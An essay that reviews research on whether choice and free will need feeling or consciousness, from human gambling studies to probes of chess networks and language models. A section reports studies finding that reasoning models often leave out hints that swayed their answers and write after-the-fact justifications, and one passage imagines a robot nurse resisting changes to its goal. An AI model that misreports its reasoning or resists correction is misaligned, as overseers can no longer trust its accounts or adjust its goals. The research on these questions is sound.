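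Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. They repeated the experiment with 40 students, asking 20 the original questions and giving the other 20 a detailed questionnaire. On the questionnaire, students rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would keep if they could have only one. A player might say that a deck pays $100 a card and that one card in ten costs $1,250. These estimates imply an average loss of $25 a card (100 − 125 = −25), which is enough to show that the deck is bad.

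The original questions gave much the same results as in 1997. When asked the detailed questions, most players could identify one of the best decks by card 20. Maia and McClelland defined the best decks by each player's experience so far, because the order of the cards makes A and B look better at the beginning. Players reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could also justify the choice with figures for the decks, so an unconscious signal wasn't needed to explain their choices.

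Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis was never about whether players know the facts. It holds that emotional signals help people act on what they know, which would explain why some patients understood the game and still lost. Maia and McClelland explained the patients' losses differently. Decks A and B look better at first, so players have to give up a preference that used to pay, and people with this kind of damage sometimes find that difficult. Bechara and colleagues answered that giving up a preference also requires an emotional signal to stop.

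Maia and McClelland had not measured skin responses, so these might still have come before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, measured both knowledge and skin responses in 32 people. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before then their anticipatory skin responses did not differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the difference in these responses in the 1997 study was not statistically significant. A later skin-conductance study, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, did not support the hypothesis either.

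The patients are still good evidence that people need some emotion-related brain process to choose well, but that process need not be a feeling. Bechara and colleagues say that somatic markers can be unconscious, and a change in sweating is not an experience. So even if Damasio is right about how people decide, his hypothesis doesn't require a chooser to feel anything. The patients also compared the decks and took cards from them, so they were making choices, even though they chose badly.

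### Feeling as a guide when instinct fails

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, makes a stronger claim. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues argue that feeling is what makes choice possible when an animal doesn't know what to do. Automatic breathing normally keeps the gases in an animal's blood in balance, but in a burning building it no longer works. An animal that couldn't register how it was doing would try things at random and survive only by luck. An animal that feels suffocation can notice whether the feeling eases or worsens with each thing it tries, and change course in time. According to *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), Solms has also proposed that animals feel growing uncertainty about meeting their needs as unpleasant and shrinking uncertainty as pleasant.

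The animal in the fire also has to keep its needs separate. If it registered only its total need, it might escape the flames, which would lower the total, and then suffocate. Solms and colleagues suggest that this is why overheating and suffocation feel different in kind, not just in degree. An animal also has to decide which need comes first. For example, someone giving a long lecture may not notice a full bladder until the lecture is over.

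They are building an artificial agent on these principles. It must find resources in a simulated world to meet three separate needs. It estimates the state of its body and surroundings from limited observations. It then works out which need is most pressing and which plan is most likely to satisfy that need, and it revises its confidence in the plan as results come in. It ranks its plans by a single number, expected free energy, but calculates that number from a model that represents the three needs separately.

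Solms and colleagues consider adapting an animal test to find out whether their agent feels. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, although cocaine does not nourish them, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like how it feels. The researchers predict that their agent would similarly return to a place with signals that used to accompany a resource, even when the resource is gone. They have not reported testing this. They concede that such behaviour would be weak evidence of feeling, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor would also keep going back. A critic could object that they had merely hijacked the agent's reward signal. The researchers reply that human addiction can be described in the same way, and that what matters is the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

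So the case that the agent feels depends on the mechanism. Solms and colleagues argue that the agent's estimates are subjective, because they belong to the agent and can differ from the facts, and that its needs are good or bad only from its own point of view. But a car's navigation system also has its own estimate of where the car is, which can be wrong. The agent does far more with its estimates, but it is not clear why the extra calculations should produce an experience. Solms and colleagues also say that a zombie agent with no felt uncertainty would notice the missing nutrition and stop visiting. This seems wrong, because limited information misleads the agent, and it would mislead an unfeeling agent with the same information just as much.

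The burning building example shows why an animal needs some signal of how well it is doing, but not that the signal has to be a feeling. A diving robot could measure how quickly its oxygen tank was emptying, try several ways out, and abandon any that made it empty faster.

### Valuing without a change in feeling

If values come from feelings, something that changes how much people value a drink should also change how they feel. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tested this in two small studies, reported in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005). Students looked at neutral faces and said whether each was male or female. Just before each one, a happy, angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds. After eight of these trials, the students received an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink. In the first study, 39 students poured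 and drank as much as they liked. In the second, 29 students took one sip and said how much they would pay for a can.

These are the estimates for thirsty students:

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Price for a can | 10 cents | Not tested | 38 cents |

The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty. They also did not change how the thirsty students said they felt, even when they were asked right after the faces appeared. The first study asked only how pleasant and how aroused students felt, but the second used 20 words such as "excited", "irritable" and "nervous". Winkielman and colleagues conclude that the faces caused an emotional reaction that changed the value of the drink without becoming conscious.

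With so few students, these estimates are uncertain. The effect on price appeared only among the roughly half who rated the drink before rating their mood. When the researchers switched to faces with the opposite expression later in the session, they found no effect. They checked awareness of the faces only in a separate test, in which students scored close to chance, but such a test can miss an occasional glimpse. They also acknowledge that they may have missed a real change in mood. Even if the result is sound, it would show only that something can change a value without changing a feeling that people can report. Because the students were thirsty and could taste the drink, it would not show that someone who felt nothing could value one.

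The faces also did not change how delicious students said the drink was, although those who had seen happy faces wanted more of it. This fits a distinction Berridge had already drawn between *wanting*, a reward's pull on behaviour, and *liking*, the pleasure it gives. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed experiments on dopamine, a chemical many people associate with pleasure, and concluded that dopamine systems are responsible for wanting rather than liking. An addict might therefore want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats seem to have wanted something they had never liked.

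If wanting determines what an animal pursues, pleasure does not directly motivate the pursuit. Pleasure may still have been necessary for the animal to learn to want the option, and wanting may involve a feeling of its own, as a cigarette craving does. In *What is an unconscious emotion*, Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argue that even liking can be unconscious, so a person can have the basic reaction of liking something without feeling any pleasure. Their view makes it harder to infer feelings from an animal's likes or to argue that liking requires feeling.

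### How a program gets its values

A learning program can reproduce what the thirsty rats did. Suppose it has a model in which the lever leads to sugar water and the chain leads to pellets, and it stores a value for each outcome. When it gets an outcome, it receives a reward, which is a number set by the programmer's rules. The difference between this reward and the stored value is the *prediction error*, and the program uses it to correct the value by a simpler version of DQN's rule:

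new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the program corrects at each update. Suppose sugar water and pellets both bring a reward of 4 when the program is in a state labelled "hungry". After long training in that state, both stored values are 4. The programmer then switches the state to "thirsty", in which sugar water brings a reward of 10. The stored values have not changed, so the program still does not favour the lever.

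Now the program gets sugar water once, without pressing anything. If α is 0.5, the new value is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. The lever is now worth 7 and the chain 4, so the program chooses the lever, although it hasn't pressed the lever since becoming "thirsty". Like the rats, it had to get the drink while "thirsty" before it would work harder for it. The calculation has no term for feeling, so the rats' need to taste the drink again can't by itself show that they feel anything, though they may.

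### Is a reward good or bad for the program?

One could accept all this and still say that the program only has numbers that determine what it does. The delivery robot's scores run from −10 to +10. Adding 100 to every score would make them all positive, and subtracting 100 would make them all negative, but the robot would take the same route in either case. For a person, choosing between two pleasures is very different from choosing between two pains. Nothing in how the robot selects a route corresponds to this difference, so it is hard to see how a late parcel could be bad for it. Giving the robot a body that could break down would not obviously change this, since running out of oil damages a car without mattering to the car.

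On the other side, a chooser's values have to rank the options, guide the selection and change when outcomes turn out better or worse than expected, and the program's numbers do all of this. A patient comparing two unpleasant treatments needs only to work out which is less bad, and she can compare them much as she would two desserts. Feelings alone would not be enough, since a passive being like List's "experience machine" could have them without ranking any options. When feelings do help people choose, they help in the same ways as the program's numbers.

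Both arguments seem right because people use "value" to mean both how a chooser ranks an option and how good that option is for the chooser. A smoker ranks a cigarette above an apple even though the apple would be better for him. The robot's scores rank its options, but they are no evidence that anything is good or bad for the robot. Comparing options requires only the ranking, so the argument from feeling doesn't show that a chooser must feel, although it may well be true that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing.

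Choosing doesn't seem to require that the options matter to the chooser. Suppose a firm pays a consultant to select the best of ten job applicants. She will never meet any of them and doesn't care who gets the job. She compares them by the firm's criteria and selects one, and it would be strange to deny that she chose. She may care about her fee or about doing her work well, but neither concern favors a particular applicant.

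## Do neural networks and language models compare options before they act?

The firm could give its ten applications to a language model instead of a consultant. The model would name an applicant and explain why, but its answer alone wouldn't show whether it had compared the applicants first. Programmers know that a chess engine compares moves because they wrote its search procedure. A language model learns its procedure in training, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it compares anything.

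### Scores for the next word

A language model produces text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, its network reads all the text so far and calculates a score for every token it knows. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the *temperature*, controls how much the highest scores dominate. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

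Suppose a model has read about the delivery robot's two routes, followed by the words "The robot should take the". It gives "tunnel" a score of 2, "bridge" 1.5 and "parcel" −1, and every other token a score low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%. At 0.5, "tunnel" rises to 73% and "parcel" falls to about 0.2%.

This step ranks tokens, much as the robot with cached values ranks routes. But a token's score reflects how well it continues the text. The word "tunnel" might score highly because the network computed each route's value, or because the word was common after similar sentences in its training data. Developers usually train a model further by rewarding good answers, so the scores depend partly on how past answers turned out. Even then, a score could be a stored recommendation, like the move probabilities AlphaZero's network provides before any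 search.

A language model could compare consequences inside the network, during the single pass that produces one set of scores. It could also compare them in writing, because each token it writes becomes part of its input at the next step. Or a separate program could have the model generate several candidates and then rank them.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Chess is useful for studying whether a network compares options internally, because researchers know what looking ahead would involve. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally searches a tree of possible moves, as AlphaZero does. The researchers removed the search and kept only the network, which reads a position and gives a probability for each move in one pass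 through 15 layers. Without search, the network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

The researchers tested the network on about 22,500 chess puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has a separate set of internal numbers, or *activations*, for each square of the board. Using a technique called *activation patching*, the researchers replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position, in which a different move was best, and measured how much less likely the network was to play the correct first move.

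Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's target, patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A small decoder trained on the network's activations identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a decoder trained on a network with random settings.

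These results go further than the recordings of rats at a junction. Johnson and Redish found activity that represented the paths ahead, but they could not show that it influenced the rat's turn. Jenner and colleagues changed the network's representation of a future move, and this changed its present move. But they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether a network compares moves by their consequences. He used 609 puzzles in which two lines were about equally good and the network gave each first move a probability of roughly one half. Patching the activations at the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. So the network's representation of where one move led affected its preference between the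 two. This is the best evidence so far that a network can compare options by their consequences in a single pass, though Cruz cautions that his methods can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Looking ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. Similarly, a human player might see that a sacrifice works but still avoid it because sacrifices usually fail.

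The network learned to copy the results of an earlier version's searches, rather than playing for rewards itself. This would rule it out as an agent on Butlin's account, but it could still be choosing by McCarthy's standard.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models don't have a separate set of activations for each possible action, so researchers looked for a task in which a later word constrains earlier ones. In a rhyming couplet, a writer who starts the second line without a rhyme in mind may find that no rhyming word fits at the end.

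Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Interventions like this worked only at the end of the first line.

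So the model represented two possible final words before it started the line, and the one it used influenced the words leading up to it. But the experiment doesn't show that the model compared them by predicting the line each would produce. It could have used one word just because that word was more strongly associated with "carrot" in the first line.

Results vary widely across other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme a model produced, or its answer to a question, by altering its activations beforehand. The effect appeared in models with as few as a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined three families of models at more than ten sizes. At the end of the first line, they could decode the coming rhyme in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information.

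The difference in methods may explain part of this disagreement. Pushing a model's activations towards a rhyme shows that the model can respond to such a push, while patching tests whether it normally relies on the information already in its activations. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports mixed results. Some models prepare for a word such as "accountant" by writing "an" instead of "a", and removing the pattern for the planned word changes what they write. When completing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

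### The option not taken

To tell whether a language model compared options, researchers need to know which word it planned to write and what it represented about the words it rejected.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small language models to find paths between numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy. For example, a model might get from 1 to 2 through 11 and 8, or through 17 and 13. The researchers summarised the model's activity before its answer as one of a limited set of codes, and measured how much this code revealed about the paths the model did not take. Their measure was mutual information:

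I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

It is 0 if knowing the code tells you nothing about the path. If there are two equally common codes and each always goes with a different path, it is log 2, or one bit.

On short paths, a model trained in the standard way carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, where it solved only 60% of the puzzles, the ratio fell to 1.45. The models evidently did more than prepare the answer they gave. But both paths were equally correct, so there was no reason to prefer one, and a model only had to pick. A network could carry information about both by marking every point on a route to the goal, without comparing the routes.

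In the single-author preprint *Before the Choice*, Sion (November 2026) looked for representations of rejected paths in a much larger model, Gemma-4-31B. In each puzzle, actions A and B led along separate branches to rewards, and the model answered with one letter. Sion trained a *probe*, a small decoder, on the activations just before the answer to identify which of six candidates was the second point on the rejected branch.

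Sion set the criterion for success in advance and ran the final test once, on 293 pairs of puzzles. The probe was right on both puzzles in 2.0% of the pairs, no better than guessing (1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 2.8%). A simple rule that used a few features of the text and the model's answer was right on both in 19.5%.

The probe's failure to detect the rejected branch is not evidence that the model never represented it. Follow-up checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify points on the chosen branch either, even when they were printed in the puzzle.

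A better probe did identify the rejected points, but they could also be inferred from the chosen ones, because there were only two points at that depth, one on each branch. A decoder that recognised the chosen point and picked the other got 81.8% of the pairs right, compared with 68.8% for the probe that looked for the rejected point directly.

Sion then designed puzzles in which the rejected branch divided, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Paired puzzles swapped the two continuations but left the model's choice and the representations of both candidates unchanged. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe with no relevant information would do at least this well about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). The probe had passed its sensitivity checks and could pick out a point on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of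 the time.

This failure is more informative, but it still doesn't show that the alternative was absent. The test covered one model, one type of decoder and the activations at one position in the text. It could also have missed a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test on 600 groups of puzzles would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed. The probe reached 70.3% in puzzles where the swapped lines came before the candidates' names and could affect how the model represented those names, so information about the rejected branch was available under some conditions.

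The target may also have been the wrong thing to look for. When the delivery robot compares 4.5 with 4, it no longer needs the situations that produced those numbers. A model might likewise calculate a branch's value and keep only the result. In exploratory tests, Sion could estimate the difference between the rewards quite accurately from the model's activations. But the rewards were printed in the puzzle, so this is not evidence that the model traced the branches.

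Decoding an alternative would not show that the model used it, either, because activations contain plenty of information that has no effect on the output, as Ma and Rui's results illustrate. To show use, a researcher has to alter the representation of the rejected option and check whether the decision changes as expected. Cruz did this in chess. Sion proposed such a test but did not run it.

### Does written reasoning settle the answer?

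Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model might write that the tunnel is worth 4.5 and the bridge 5.8, and then recommend the bridge. If the recommendation depends on those sentences, the model compared the options in text we can read. But the model might have already settled on the bridge and written the calculation to fit, like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they hadn't chosen.

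In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

The written reasoning therefore often left out something that influenced the answer, just as the voter's account left out the order of names on the ballot. The rest of the reasoning may still have affected the answer. For example, the professor's opinion could lead a model to examine one answer more closely and then reach that answer by reasoning.

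In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, probably didn't get both answers from its arguments. They found such after-the-fact justification at a rate of 13% in GPT-4o mini and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

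*Reasoning Theater* (2026), by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, compared what models wrote with their activations as they wrote it, using probes to detect when a model had become confident of its final answer. On easy factual questions, this often happened long before the text gave any sign of it, and stopping the model at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, stopping early saved up to 30%, so more of that writing seems to have been needed.

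*Therefore I Am. I Think* studied models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision from a model's activations before the model wrote any reasoning. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasons for the new decision.

Predicting a decision early does not prove that the decision was already final. In the scanner study by Soon and colleagues, too, early activity might have reflected only a slight leaning. The 7% figure suggests that in some models the early signal had little effect on what happened later, but the 79% figure is harder to explain as a slight leaning.

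The most convincing cases of a model comparing options in writing are problems it can't solve otherwise. If it fails when it has to answer at once, succeeds after working through the alternatives in writing, and changes its answer when someone alters an intermediate result, the writing is part of how it selects. On easy questions, the same model may write a very similar passage after it has already selected an answer.

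### A program that compares for the model

Companies rarely use a language model on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, runs tools and keeps track of what has happened. The harness can repeat a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing the result without a person guiding each step.

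A harness can also search a tree of options. Shunyu Yao and colleagues built one called Tree of Thoughts in 2023 and tested it on a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program has the model rate how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24, keeps the most promising sets and continues from those. From 4, 4 and 10, the steps 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 complete the solution. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out one line of reasoning and 74% with the search.

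In this case we know that the system compares options by what they lead to, because its code specifies this. The model generates and evaluates the options and the program selects among them, so the comparison depends on both. A simpler harness might have a model write five replies, score each with a second model and show the user only the one with the highest score. The user couldn't tell from the reply whether the system had compared anything.

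### Do models have stable preferences?

A model that compares options has to rank them somehow, and a ranking that changed with every rewording of the question would hardly count as a preference.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, then fitted a standard model of noisy preferences:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

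Each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and Φ converts the result into a probability. For example, if two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their average values differ by 1, the model should prefer the one with the higher average about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models also almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which would make a consistent ranking impossible. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

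Critics suspect that some of these results come from how the questions were asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that forcing a model to choose one of two answers can make it appear to have a preference. When they allowed GPT-4o to treat lives as equal, it mostly did, so its ranking of nationalities may have come from how it breaks ties. The objection is weaker when outcomes differ greatly in value, because a model then gives the same answer however the question is asked.

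In 2024, Geoff Keeling and colleagues tested whether language models make trade-offs. They told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, then added that the highest-scoring option carried a pain penalty of a stated intensity, or that a lower-scoring option brought pleasure. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, chose the most points when the stated pain was mild but mostly switched to another option once it passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain penalty however mild it was.

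We would expect a system that weighs one consideration against another to switch at a threshold. Biologists look for similar trade-offs in animals, for example by testing how strong a shock a hermit crab will tolerate before it leaves a good shell. Unlike the crab, which receives a shock, the model only read a sentence about pain. It had also learned from vast amounts of text in which people put up with mild pain for a reward and avoid severe pain. Keeling and colleagues did not claim that the models felt anything.

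Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behavior in a simple virtual environment. The two often matched, but the models' ratings of their own well-being shifted after trivial changes to the prompt. There is reasonably good evidence that rankings guide selection in some models and some tasks, but these results don't show that an outcome is good or bad for the model.

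### A workspace inside a language model

The evidence so far concerns whether models represent and rank options. A further question is whether they have anything like awareness of those options, in Block's sense of information available for reasoning, report and control.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something functionally like the global workspace in Baars's theory. They think a small set of representations plays the role that broadcast information plays in that theory, while most of the model's processing happens outside that set.

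Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains how the researchers looked for this set. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, identifies the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change after a small change in each input. The researchers averaged these effects over many contexts, so the tool can detect a concept that a model is ready to express even if the concept doesn't appear in that particular response. For instance, a model planning the robot's route might be ready to mention that the bridge could be closed, and use this in its recommendation, without writing "closed". The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of the model's middle layers.

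The workspace is supposed to matter for reporting, deliberate reasoning and the flexible use of information, while routine processing should continue without it. People show a similar division between unfamiliar sequences of steps and well-practised ones. The chess engine considered earlier can use a move's score in only one comparison. If this account of the workspace is right, a language model could use the same piece of information to describe an option, reason about it and reject it.

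The method partly guarantees one of these results, because a tool that looks for representations the model is ready to put into words will find representations it can report. It is more significant if the model also needs those same representations for reasoning.

The finding also doesn't show that models compare options in the workspace. A consequence might appear there while the model weighs it elsewhere. Carruthers thinks that people's decisions, similarly, never enter their workspace.

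Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses "consciously accessible" for brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. These are all forms of access so, as with LIDA, whether the result is also evidence of experience depends on whether experience is anything more than access.

Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside opinions are useful. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a commentary by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory that inspired much of the work. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response, so they were not entirely detached reviewers. No separate team has yet run a comparable test of whether options a model rejects pass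 through its workspace before it answers.

### Do language-model agents have functional free will?

In a 2025 article in *AI and Ethics*, the philosopher Frank Martela goes further and argues that some systems that combine a language model with a harness have *functional free will*. His three conditions, which draw on Dennett and List, are much the same as List's and don't include consciousness.

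Martela's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. Its harness gives GPT-4 information about what the agent is carrying and what is nearby. GPT-4 writes brief reasoning and proposes a next task, such as making a pickaxe, then writes code to carry it out. If the code fails, GPT-4 reads the error and tries again. The harness stores working code for the agent to reuse. Martela also describes an imaginary military drone. He concludes that we can't understand or predict either system well without treating it as an agent that chooses.

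Voyager does better on List's test than the thermostat or even the chess engine, because nobody can explain its next task by following the billions of calculations inside GPT-4. It also seems to have control in List's sense, because if the proposed task were catching fish instead of making a pickaxe, the agent would run different code.

Martela's argument that Voyager has alternatives is weaker if choosing means comparing options. Voyager can do many things in Minecraft, but its harness prompts GPT-4 for only one next task. It doesn't collect several proposals and rank them, as Tree of Thoughts does. Any comparison must therefore happen in GPT-4's written reasoning or inside the network. The written reasoning might mention only the task GPT-4 proposes, or justify a task GPT-4 had already settled on. Predicting Voyager's behaviour successfully from its goals doesn't rule out either possibility,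 just as it couldn't distinguish the two noughts-and-crosses programs.

An engineer could remove much of the doubt about whether Voyager compares options by changing its harness. The harness could prompt GPT-4 to propose five tasks, predict the likely outcome of each and score those outcomes, then run the code for the highest-scoring task. Voyager would then compare its options by their predicted consequences, whatever happened inside the network. It might play no better, and an observer watching it dig for iron might not notice any difference.

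## Do free will and responsibility require consciousness?

Suppose the altered Voyager shares its Minecraft world with other players, and the highest-scoring of its five tasks is to tear up another player's railway for the iron. Voyager compares its options and settles on one, so by the definition used here it chooses to take the rails. The owner might be furious, but she would probably complain to whoever was running Voyager, and few people would think the program itself deserved blame.

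People can choose without deserving blame. A toddler can pass over a soft ball and pick a hard one to throw at his sister, but nobody holds him responsible as they would an adult. So a system that chooses may still lack something that freedom or responsibility requires. The dispute is over whether consciousness is one of those requirements.

Many philosophers use "free will" to mean the control over actions that a person needs to deserve praise or blame. In this sense, anyone without free will is not responsible. List separates free will from responsibility because his three conditions for free will do not involve right and wrong, so a system could meet them all and still lack the moral capacities that responsibility requires. If List is right, showing that nobody could fairly blame an unconscious system would not show that it lacks free will.

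### What people say about robots

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked people to imagine robots that live among humans and behave just like them. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the robots do none of these things. A robot called Sal then finds a wallet and, depending on the version, steals it or returns it. Participants who read that the robots were conscious tended to judge Sal free and morally responsible, and to blame or praise him. The others tended not to, although Sal behaved the same way.

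In the same paper, Shepherd also found that people thought free will depends much more on whether conscious states produce an action than on whether the action fits the person's long-standing values and character.

The study of Sal doesn't show which part of the description mattered. The unconscious robots had no feelings and did not consciously deliberate, and some participants may have concluded that the robots did not deliberate at all.

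In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to separate these features with two studies of students at Georgia State University. In the first, 324 students read about the everyday behaviour of either robots or people. For example, Taylor yells when a car door closes on Taylor's hand, and Ryan stands in a shop for a minute deciding between two cereals. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They credited the robots with less free will, responsibility, emotion and reasoning than the people, although both behaved identically. Their average ratings of the robots were near the middle of the scale, so many students were probably unsure. Ratings did not detectably differ between robots that had learned how to behave and robots that engineers had fully programmed in advance.

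In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots really feel pain, see colours and have emotions or that they only appear to. This time the description did not mention deliberation. Calling the robots conscious raised their free-will score by 0.31, which seems to be in points on the seven-point scale. To find out why, the researchers looked at three other things that the description had changed:

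| What students attributed to the robots | Increase when the robots were conscious | Increase in free-will score for each extra point | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, shame, pride, regret, caring and similar emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions such as fear and happiness | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations, such as the smell of food | 0.91 | 0.04 (not reliable) | 0.04 |

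The last column estimates how much of the increase in free will each of these could explain, and the three figures add up to nearly all of it. Once the researchers took all three into account, calling the robots conscious made no further difference. The best predictor was the group of emotions in the top row, which Nahmias and colleagues call Strawsonian after the philosopher Peter Strawson. He argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is closely connected with feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt.

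This is fairly weak evidence. The effect on free will was small and only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The researchers also did not vary the emotions separately, so students may have credited the robots with guilt because they already thought the robots were free. Calling the robots conscious did not change how well students thought the robots could reason, so the researchers left reasoning out of the analysis in the table. The study therefore can't show that feeling matters more than reasoning. The description also did not reliably change how responsible the robots seemed, which conflicts with Shepherd's result.

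The free-will score also combined statements about having free will with statements about being able to make choices. A low score might mean that a student thought the unconscious robots made choices but not freely, or made no choices at all.

### Must a free agent care?

Nahmias and colleagues suggest that free will is linked to consciousness because a free agent must be able to care about its choices and their outcomes. To care about something, an agent must be able to feel joy or satisfaction when it goes well and disappointment or suffering when it goes badly. On this account, an agent that can't feel anything doesn't have free will.

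Nahmias and colleagues draw on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, who came to see caring as central to free action, and Chandra Sripada. In Sripada's example, a man called Paul cares about children in Sudan, so he is liable to feel sadness and despair if things get worse for them. Because most choices affect other people, Nahmias and colleagues think a free agent must also be able to feel emotions such as guilt and gratitude.

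The proposal allows choice without feeling. Nahmias and colleagues accept that an unfeeling robot might evaluate options and even reason in complex ways, but they think it would not care what it decided. They can also accept that the consultant who didn't care which applicant got the job chose freely, because their proposal requires only that she be able to care about things.

The weakest part of the proposal is the step from caring to feeling. Sripada defines caring partly by what it does. People's cares give rise to many of their other desires, and people want to keep them. A robot nurse that put a patient's recovery before everything else, dropped other work when he got worse, and resisted attempts to change its goal would show much of this pattern whether or not it felt anything. Nahmias and colleagues would say that a robot that can't feel sad for him doesn't really care. But it is unclear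 why freedom should depend on the sadness and not on the rest of the pattern, since sadness would make the robot's existence worse without obviously giving it more control over what it does.

Surveys can show what people mean by "free will". If most people would never apply the phrase to something without feelings, a philosopher who says that an unfeeling robot has free will may be using the phrase in a different sense. Nahmias and colleagues think such a philosopher should at least explain why most people connect free will with feelings and why they are wrong to do so. One possible explanation is that people have only ever blamed conscious beings, so they have never had to consider free will apart from consciousness.

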